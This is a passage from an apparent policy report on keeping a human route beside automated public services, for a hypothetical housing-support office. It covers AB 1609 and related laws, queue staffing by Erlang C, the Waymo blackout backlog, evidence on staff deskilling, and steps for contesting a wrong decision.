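For waiting times, the office needs a maximum as well as an average. If 95 callers wait two minutes and five wait an hour and a half, the average is 6.4 minutes, which does not show that some callers waited far longer. The Blueprint asks organisations to publish both figures, along with how many people choose the human route and how many have to ask more than once.

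### Where the exit appears

The option to use the non-automated route should appear on the first screen, in the same place on every later screen, and on every letter. It also has to appear before the login page, since some of the people who need it can't log in.

In *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents. More than half said they would give an automated system three minutes at most. More than half also said they had tried to get round a chatbot, often by shouting "human" or "person", and 17% resorted to swearing. The office's phone software should treat both the shouting and the swearing as requests to leave the automated system. An exit that appears after five minutes will come too late for many callers.

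Organisations often have a financial reason to hide the option to reach a person. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes "containment", an industry measure of how many conversations never reach a paid employee. It counts a customer who gives up as a success, just like one who got an answer. Pricing can create a similar incentive. The software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). This spares the buyer from paying twice, but it also means that Zendesk earns more when fewer people reach staff. The office should count tenants who left the chat without a result separately from those who got one, and it should not let the supplier decide where the option to reach a person appears.

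### Carrying the case over

When a tenant moves to a caseworker, the caseworker should receive her messages, her documents, the date she first made contact and the date her rent is due, but not the model's conclusions. The caseworker also needs to see what the chat told the tenant, because she may have acted on it, as Jake Moffatt did when he bought his Air Canada ticket.

The office does not show caseworkers the model's draft decision, its confidence score or the claim's place in the ranking before they decide. It should also withhold any summary the model wrote, even though a summary saves a minute of reading. If the summary omits that the tenant's employer has cut her hours, the caseworker will probably make the same mistake as the model. After recording their own decision, staff can open the draft to compare.

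### Phone, counter and paper

Each way of reaching the office excludes somebody. Phoning is quick but difficult for people who are deaf or have run out of credit. A counter works well for a tenant with many documents, if she can travel and get time off work. Paper is slow, but it leaves her with a copy and still works when the network is down. The office needs all three, with cases from each going into a single list that staff sort by the date the rent is due.

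Paper forms can end up going through the model without anyone deciding that they should. If the post room scans them into the same software that reads online applications, the model still reads the form of a tenant who chose paper to avoid it, and handwriting is harder to read than typed text. A member of staff has to type in the details from the form, or at least check every field against it.

### Proving identity without a smartphone

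Colorado's unemployment benefits system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone, and no human alternative was readily available. The Blueprint cites this case and reports that the requirement denied many people access to benefits. Applicants without a smartphone couldn't get past this first step, so good staff at later stages would not have helped them. An identity check therefore needs its own non-automated route.

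The housing-support office can make the check depend on what could go wrong:

- Explaining the rules requires no proof of identity.
- To pay rent to a landlord whose bank details are already on the account, staff call the tenant back on the number they hold and ask about recent payments. An impostor would gain little, since the money goes to the landlord.
- To change the bank details, the tenant shows a document at the counter or reads out a code that the office has posted to her home. This takes longer, and it should, because a thief would start here.

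Some tenants have no passport or driving licence and have recently moved. For them, the office could accept confirmation from a social worker or a shelter.

### Staff who can decide, and no penalty for asking

The Blueprint also describes a patient whose hospital software confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but the doctors were afraid to override the system even though they had the training and the facts, and she went without pain relief. Formal authority may therefore not be enough. A caseworker at the housing-support office must be able to correct the record, stop an automatic letter and issue a payment of an ordinary amount without a supervisor's approval. The office must also make clear that nobody will be blamed for disagreeing with the model in good faith.

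The Blueprint says that people who opt out should not be "disadvantaged for that choice". At the office, the tenant's claim keeps its original date, the same rules and amounts apply, and choosing to deal with a person never triggers an extra fraud check. She can go back to the chat whenever she likes.

Speed is harder to equalise, because the model can pay in seconds and a caseworker might take two days. This is tolerable as long as the delay doesn't harm her, which is why the timeliness requirement is counted back from the day the rent is due. The office should tell her the real wait for a call ("about 12 minutes at the moment"), because a vague warning that calls "may take much longer" is an easy way to keep people in the chat.

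### Why reading out the model's answer is not an alternative

Suppose the model has wrongly assessed 100 claims as ineligible and all 100 tenants phone. Staff who just read out the model's result will repeat all 100 mistakes. Suppose instead that caseworkers decide from the application and the rent account, and normally err in 3% of cases. They would repeat about three of the mistakes, if these claims are no harder than usual.

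The reader may even make things worse. A tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer may stop doubting it when a friendly person confirms it, even though that person has added no information. She is then less likely to contest the result.

An office can easily test whether its phone line depends on the model by switching the model off. The route is independent if staff can still decide claims, but if they start telling callers that "the system is down", they were relying on the model to decide. A search tool that only finds the right page of the rulebook is a milder dependence, but staff should be able to manage without it.

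### What California requires from 2027

California has turned part of this into law for large companies. AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, passed the Assembly by 58 votes to 18 and the Senate by 29 to 9. The governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and PYMNTS reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The enacted text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally that provide goods and services to California residents. It excludes services, or parts of services, that have a free option. An earlier version covered only companies that offered a chatbot. The final version dropped that condition, so it also covers companies that have only an old phone menu.

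During its regular business hours, a company must let customers ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. A common command, a menu choice or a spoken request is enough. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give an appointment within one business day for a person to call or connect. Certain pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. Once the customer has reached a person, the company must try in good faith to keep each wait under 15 minutes and total waiting under an hour.

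Under the enacted text, the company chooses between the 15 minutes and the appointment, so someone whose card stops working on a Friday afternoon may have to wait until Monday for a call. In the April version, the customer chose and also got an estimate of the wait. The good-faith standard is also generous, because a company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, even if some customers wait much longer.

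The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals' communications about health care, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for business customers, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules. It does not cover public bodies.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes, so a single fine is trivial for it. Fines could add up if a court treated each stranded customer as a separate violation, but the text is unclear on this.

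A company does not violate the law if it cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control, or because of an emergency. The examples of emergencies include "information technology or telecommunications outages". The emergency excuse doesn't require the cause to be outside the company's control, so read literally, it could cover an outage the company caused itself. A company whose chatbot fails while its phones still work can presumably still comply. But if everything fails together, customers lose both the automated service and the right to a person, and the law gives the company no reason to prepare a fallback.

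AB 1609 doesn't require the person to be able to help, either. It defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf, and an agent who can only read out the chatbot's answer meets that definition.

### The arguments over AB 1609

Much of the published opposition concerns a bill that no longer exists. The California Legislature amended it repeatedly, and the changes were large.

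| | Version of 19 March 2026 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Connect the customer | Make a good-faith effort |
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Hold limits | 5 minutes at a time, 10 in total | 15 minutes at a time, 1 hour in total |
| Hours | 8 am to 6 pm every day | The company's regular business hours |
| Phone line | Compulsory for online sellers | Optional for companies without one, if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
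| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 9 April on behalf of 11 trade groups, criticised the March version. It argued that short time limits would make staff rush, causing errors and weakening security. Its best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. Checking the death, the caller's identity and the legal authority takes time, and rushing these checks increases the risk of fraud. The letter also predicted that compulsory phone lines would require each business to have dozens of call centres, but gave no supporting calculation.

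The legislature addressed most of these objections. By the first hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) noted that the opponents were responding to a previous version and that the good-faith standard had significantly reduced the burden. After further amendments in June, an industry coalition still objected that fixed times could stop companies from putting urgent calls first. This objection is partly valid for the final law, which sets the same 15-minute target for calls about a lost parcel and a stolen card, although the company can give the parcel caller an appointment.

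*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), published on 25 March by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also responds to the five-minute version. It argues that because demand rises and falls, a fixed limit would force companies to hire staff for the peaks that chatbots are meant to absorb. It adds that companies would not have to log their response times, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated failures from complaints alone. The longer limits answer the first objection fairly well. The second is now stronger, because the enacted law has neither the tracking mechanisms that the original January text called for nor the complaints process in the March version.

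Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers' problems are resolved, by a person or a machine. That is a better goal than a time limit, since reaching a person in 14 minutes is no use if the person can't help. But somebody has to judge whether a problem was resolved, and a company that judges by containment would count the problems of everyone who gave up as resolved.

The bill's sponsor is District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members do customer-service work. It argues that chatbots trap people in loops of scripted replies, which can put their health, jobs and basic needs at risk, and that unchecked automation displaces workers. The union openly states its interest in the second point. In *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, the bill's author gives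 the example of someone trying to refill a prescription or sort out a billing problem.

There is decent evidence that people want the option of a human. The committee's analysis cites a 2024 paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Riverside, California, made AI optional on its 311 information line, and 93% of callers pick a person, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). These figures don't show that people get better answers from humans, but they do suggest that a clearly marked route to a person will be popular, so the housing-support office needs to know it has the staff before it promises anyone 15 minutes.

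### Other rights to reach a person

No rule in the table covers all three exits fully, and most do not apply to public services.

| Rule | Main exit it covers | What the person gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Leaving midway | A person in 15 minutes, or an appointment | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's proposed rule | Leaving midway | A place in the queue for a person, or another way to make contact | Proposed 20 October 2026 |
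| EU rules on distance financial services | Leaving midway | Human help, mainly before signing a contract | Application date 19 June 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Opting out at the start | A decision without the automated system, or an appeal to a person | Compliance due 1 January 2027 |
| France's Conseil d'État ruling | Moving after a failure | Help with the online form, then another way to apply | Since June 2022 |

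New York City's proposal is the most specific about how customers reach a person. By Brinsa's account, a business would have to offer a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line for a person and gives an estimated wait. If a business offered no route to human help, the city would presume it was acting deceptively unless it proved otherwise. The rule covers phone menus as well as chatbots, and Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that businesses would have to disclose the automation at the start.

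Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly when a chatbot can't help them. The duty is limited, because a business can instead offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address and a contact form, if nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long. The city calls its rule the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

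The proposal's record-keeping requirements are better than California's. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a summary on Brinsa's own site, businesses would have to count conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Repeat contacts are a rough sign that the first conversation failed, so this count would make a standard like Reason's easier to enforce. The count would still miss people who gave up for good, and the logs would not show whether the person who eventually answered fixed anything.

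Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July that "shoppers" would soon be able to ask for a person under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing. The description best fits Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance. If so, the right is narrower than the headline suggests, because it would help someone buying insurance or a loan online but not someone with a complaint about a clothes shop.

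California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, let people opt out when a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision about lending, housing, education, work or health care. They do not cover conversations. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so a person may have to go through the automated decision first. The regulations define human involvement much better than AB 1609 does. The human involved must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so reading out a result is not enough.

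These regulations cover businesses, so they don't apply to a public housing office either. The French ruling is more relevant to such an office. The government had made some foreigners apply for residence permits online, and lawyers' groups and charities challenged this. On 3 June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the state may make an online procedure compulsory only if it guarantees people normal access to the service. Since these applications were complex and many applicants struggled with computers, the state had to help them use the website. It also had to provide another way to apply for anyone who still couldn't because of the site's design or a malfunction.

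An outage therefore triggers the duty in France but can suspend it in California. In France, though, the applicant has to try the website first and may have to show that it didn't work. The housing-support office should not ask for such proof, because a tenant whose rent is due in two days can't spend one of them gathering it.

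## Staffing the human route and keeping people able to do the work

The housing-support office wants 95% of callers to reach a person within 15 minutes. Meeting this target depends mostly on how many cases reach its eight caseworkers, and a fault in the model can multiply that number by ten.

### Waiting on an ordinary day

The caseworkers can handle 80 six-minute cases an hour and only 60 arrive, but some people still wait because cases don't arrive at even intervals. Ten tenants may call within two minutes, and then nobody may call for five minutes.

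In 1917, the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for working out how often telephone callers have to wait. Engineers now call it Erlang C. It starts from the workload, a, which is the number of cases an hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. The office's workload is 60 × 0.1 = 6, enough to keep six people busy all the time. For n caseworkers:

share who wait = T ÷ (S + T)

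S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

T = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. S adds up the relative chances that zero to seven of the eight caseworkers are busy, when a new caller gets through at once. T is the relative chance that all eight are busy. With a = 6 and n = 8, S is 300.1 and T is 166.6, so about 36% of callers wait. The mean wait is that share divided by the spare capacity, or 0.36 ÷ 20 hours, about 1.1 minutes.

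| Cases an hour | Share who wait | Mean wait | Share who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36% | 1.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| 70 | 64% | 3.8 minutes | 5.2% |
| 75 | 81% | 9.7 minutes | 23% |
| 78 | 92% | 28 minutes | 56% |
| 80 or more | Eventually everyone | Keeps growing | Eventually everyone |

The office narrowly misses its target at 70 cases an hour, so it can use only about ten of its 20 spare places. The hand-off threshold calculated earlier would fill all 20 with doubtful outputs, and the queue would grow without limit. The office has to raise the threshold or hire more people.

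Erlang C assumes that nobody gives up waiting, that the call rate stays steady long enough for the queue to settle, and that people call independently of each other. An office that starts each morning with an empty queue will do better than the row for 78 indicates. Assuming independence is more dangerous, because an outage sends everyone to the same queue for the same reason.

### When the model fails or a check stops too much

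Suppose the model fails for two hours and the office sends all 600 requests an hour to its eight caseworkers. Together they can handle 80 an hour, so the queue grows by 520 an hour and 1,040 people are waiting when the model returns. The caseworkers then go back to receiving their normal 60 requests an hour, which leaves them time for 20 an hour from the backlog. If all eight are working and nobody gives up waiting, clearing it takes 52 hours, or six and a half working days.

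If staff take cases in order of arrival, the last person to join the queue during the outage waits 13 working hours. People who call the next morning about something else wait almost as long. Some tenants will give up, which shortens the queue without helping them, and others will call again and take up two places.

A queue can also build up while everything appears to work. The output check in the earlier example stops 392 of every 10,000 outputs. If the office sends each of these to a caseworker, its 540 outputs an hour add 21 cases, bringing the total to about 81 an hour. Staff fall behind by roughly one case an hour, which is easy to miss on any one day, but after four weeks about 190 people are waiting.

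A ninth caseworker would stop the queue from growing and bring the mean wait to 4.7 minutes, and a tenth would cut it to 1.4 minutes. Alternatively, lowering the check's false-block rate from 3% to 1% would remove about 11 cases an hour, slightly more than one caseworker can handle. The cost of a guardrail should therefore include the staff who handle the cases it blocks.

### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

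On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The worker advises but does not drive, and the car waits for the answer.

On most days such requests are rare and have unrelated causes, so a small team can answer them promptly. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to send one. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

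Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed from noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. The company suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some later accounts, including the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, wrongly report the number of stops as the number of cars.

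The delays also affected people who had never booked Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from the city's emergency services, lists 31 calls from 911 dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had stopped, presumably because refusing new passengers didn't free cars that were already stuck. The city cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

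Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure". He thought that the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems, but that the cars' software had not failed. The company suspended service 55 minutes after the surge, which supports his criticism. But if the cars did cope until late afternoon, suspending service at the first dark signal would have been too early.

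Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests, although some experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than a shortage of staff. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping them in the wrong order would have achieved little. Smith also argues that a car paused in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, should not count as having reached a safe state.

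#### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Company representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Reducing requests is probably more useful than improving staffing, because no affordable team could answer requests from hundreds of cars at once.

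The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, though work on them had begun long before the blackout. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size. Companies must now report cars that get stuck in traffic and need a person to drive or retrieve them. Previously, the DMV learned of such cases only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same paper states that the cars in the blackout ultimately completed their trips, but Waymo's own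 crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 of them.

Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the state's rules did not adequately cover major incidents, and cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). In August, state regulators nevertheless approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

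A bill before the California Legislature, SB 1246, proposed at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. For the 829 cars in the blackout area, that would have meant 277 people, most of them with little to do on a normal day. San Francisco asked instead for mandatory emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the size of the fleet. This seems more likely to work, provided the exercises include many simultaneous requests.

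### Preparing for a surge

The housing-support office can't afford to staff for the worst case either. Keeping up with 600 cases an hour would take at least 60 caseworkers, and the office needs only eight on a normal day.

Limiting how many requests reach the caseworkers is much cheaper. If the ordinary ones wait for the model instead, a two-hour outage leaves a backlog of 1,080. Under the contract assumed earlier, the model can take 360 of these an hour on top of new requests, so it clears the backlog in three hours rather than 52. Meanwhile, the caseworkers handle their usual 60 cases and up to ten urgent ones from the model's queue. The office's fixed-rules form and stored answers to common questions reduce the load further.

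Taking urgent cases first adds little to the wait for the others. Suppose ten of 75 cases an hour are urgent. If staff take everyone in order of arrival, the mean wait is 9.7 minutes. If they take urgent cases first, tenants with urgent cases wait about 40 seconds on average and the others about 11 minutes. This works only while urgent cases are a small share of the total. The sorting also has to work without the model, so the office should ask every tenant when the rent is due and rely on the word list that backs up its detector for urgent messages.

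Waymo's emergency hotline became overloaded, along with everything else, when dispatchers needed it most. The office should give shelters, courts and social workers a separate number and assign one caseworker to it, even if that person is sometimes idle while others are busy.

Call-backs spare tenants from holding, but staff still have the same amount of work. The office should offer a specific time, keep the tenant's place and original date, and try at least twice, since someone at work may miss the first call. It also has to count promised calls in the queue. Otherwise, it can report a two-minute phone wait while hundreds of people are still waiting for a call.

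Reserve staff are most useful after the outage. Four trained colleagues from other departments would raise capacity from 80 to 120 cases an hour and cut the time to clear 1,040 cases from 52 hours to about 17. They need working logins and up-to-date knowledge of the rules beforehand, because the experienced caseworkers won't have time to teach them that day.

The office should decide in advance when to stop passing ordinary cases to staff, and let the duty caseworker stop them without asking a manager. The number of new cases is a better trigger than the average wait, which rises only after a queue has formed. Staff normally receive five cases every five minutes. By chance, 15 or more would arrive in five minutes only about once in nine weeks, whereas a full outage would bring 15 in 90 seconds. If the office took 55 minutes to react during an outage, as Waymo did, about 477 people would be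 waiting.

Stopping a service also harms people. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the road during major events could only be a short-term answer, because a janitor still has to get home at night. At the housing-support office, "stopping" should therefore mean that ordinary requests wait while urgent cases still reach a person.

### Whether people lose the skill

Having reserve staff and queue rules does little good if caseworkers can no longer decide a claim without the model. They still get plenty of practice, but mostly on unusual cases. In an outage, they have to decide the ordinary claims that the model has been handling for months.

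The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

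This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the patients probably remained.

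Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, but a change in patients or workload would explain the drop at least as well.

A prospective trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

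The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with an estimated fall of 31% for adenomas in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of skill loss. The evidence is a good reason to measure caseworkers' skills, but not to assume that they are declining.

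Research on pilots suggests which skills to measure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but a similar pattern seems likely in an office. A caseworker will probably remember how to enter a payment long after becoming slow at working out which rule applies to irregular wages.

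Taking over a case midway is harder than starting one. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that people kept out of the loop by automation are less aware of the situation and do worse when they take over. This is another reason to pass on the tenant's documents and the chat's earlier answers with the case.

### What hospitals learned from working on paper

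Hospitals lose access to their electronic records during planned updates as well as faults and cyberattacks, so they have more experience than most organisations of working without computers. Larsen and colleagues, in *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), searched about 80,000 safety reports from a large US hospital group and found 76 about problems while records were unavailable. Nearly half involved laboratory orders or results. In 46% of the reports, staff had no downtime procedure or had not followed it. The reports include only problems that someone noticed and recorded, so they can't show how often downtime causes harm, but they suggest that having a written procedure is not enough.

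Paper procedures may also have to last much longer than a morning. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems and staff went back to pen and paper. Restoring the systems took about four months.

Hospitals commonly keep paper forms on the wards and a read-only copy of recent records on a computer that works without the network. The housing-support office could do the same with its claim form, the current income limits and a copy of the rent accounts, made each morning and sorted by the date the rent is due. Each paper form needs a printed number that matches one payment, or the office may pay a tenant twice when staff enter the forms later. Eight caseworkers could complete 160 forms in two hours, and one person entering them at two minutes each would need more than five hours.

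### A practice schedule

No study has established how often caseworkers should practise. If the Polish decline was real, it appeared within about three months, so a yearly test would catch a similar decline too late.

| How often | What staff do | What the office records |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Each caseworker decides ten ordinary claims from the original documents, without any output from the model | Errors and minutes per claim |
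| Monthly | Caseworkers lose access to everything the model produces for two hours | Claims they could not decide, and why |
| Quarterly | Reserve staff work half a day on the phones | Failed logins, errors and speed |
| Twice a year | The team works on paper for a morning, then enters the results | Missing cases and duplicate payments |

The weekly claims should be recent ones whose right result the office has already established, so that a mistake made during practice doesn't harm a tenant. They total 80 a week, or two an hour. Even if staff couldn't fit them into quiet moments, the mean wait would rise only from 1.1 to 1.4 minutes.

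The monthly exercise must switch the model off only for caseworkers, because switching it off for tenants as well would create the backlog of 1,040 that the exercise is meant to prepare for.

In one quarter, the eight caseworkers would decide 1,040 practice claims. They would make about 31 mistakes at their usual 3% error rate and about 62 if the rate doubled, a difference too large to be due to chance. The office should not use these figures to judge individuals, because one person's 130 claims would contain only about four mistakes at the usual rate and eight at the higher one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the team's errors rise, the office should have everyone decide more of their ordinary claims without the model, and check whether the rise is concentrated in one type of claim or one recently changed rule.

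## Letting people contest a decision and putting it right

A caseworker who can still decide a claim without the model can also review a wrong decision. Suppose the tenant whom the office refused on 2 November rereads her payslip. The decision letter gives her monthly income as $2,550, but the payslip covers five weeks. She earned $510 a week, which is $2,210 a month, below the $2,400 limit. The model misread the payslip, and Ana Ruiz, the caseworker who checked it, did not notice the dates.

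### The review, step by step

The tenant contests the decision on 6 November, ten days before her rent is due. The office then takes eight steps:

1. Staff accept the challenge by phone, on paper, at the counter or online. "This is wrong" is enough, and she does not have to name a procedure. They record the date and tell her when to expect an answer.
2. They pause the harm. This is simple when the office is collecting a debt or about to stop a payment. Freezing a refusal would still leave her without the rent, so the office pays part of it now or asks the landlord to wait until a stated date.
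3. A manager assigns a caseworker who did not make the decision and does not report to Ruiz.
4. The reviewer sends the tenant the figures the office used, asks what is wrong with them, and accepts documents the office has not seen before. If the office can check a fact itself, it does not ask her to prove it.
5. The reviewer decides afresh from the payslip and the rent account, and writes down the result and the reasons before opening the model's draft or Ruiz's decision.
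6. Staff correct every copy of the income figure, including any in the ranking software or in data sent to another agency. If one wrong copy survives, the model may refuse her again in December.
7. The office repairs what has already happened. It pays what it would have paid on 2 November, refunds any late fee, and corrects anything it told the landlord.
8. Staff search all earlier refusals for payslips that cover more than a month, and correct those decisions without waiting for the tenants to complain.

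The August draft rules in the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) cover much of this procedure. They require the reviewer, "whenever feasible", to be someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of whoever did. Automated decision-making technology may not assist the review. The organisation must suspend the outcome where possible, confirm the request within 10 days and answer within 45. Its reasons must address the person's own evidence, so a general description of how the system works is not enough.

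The draft also assigns the burden of proof sensibly. If an organisation got information from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that the information is wrong is enough to establish that it is wrong.

Other parts of the draft are weaker. Forty-five days is far too long for someone whose rent is due in ten. The draft also allows a review that only checks whether the software worked. In one of its examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that her credit score was below the threshold. A reviewer who did the same for the tenant would only confirm that $2,550 is more than $2,400. The rule on human review also doesn't require anyone to look for other people affected by the same fault.

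### Rights to contest in December 2026

#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, and a public housing office would normally need such a law.

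The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) narrowed the large gap that the word "solely" had seemed to leave. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The judges rejected this argument where the lender draws strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

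The judges were concerned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had made no decision. The ruling matters to any office that buys scores from a supplier. It does not settle how much reliance counts as "strongly", and a bank that often approves people with low scores would be a harder case.

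#### The UK's replacement rules

The UK has kept the GDPR as domestic law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

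An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health or ethnicity. If the housing-support office were in the UK and its model took a tenant's disability into account, the office would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

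The tenant's ability to challenge a decision matters much more under the UK approach, because there is less to stop the office from automating it.

#### Colorado's new law

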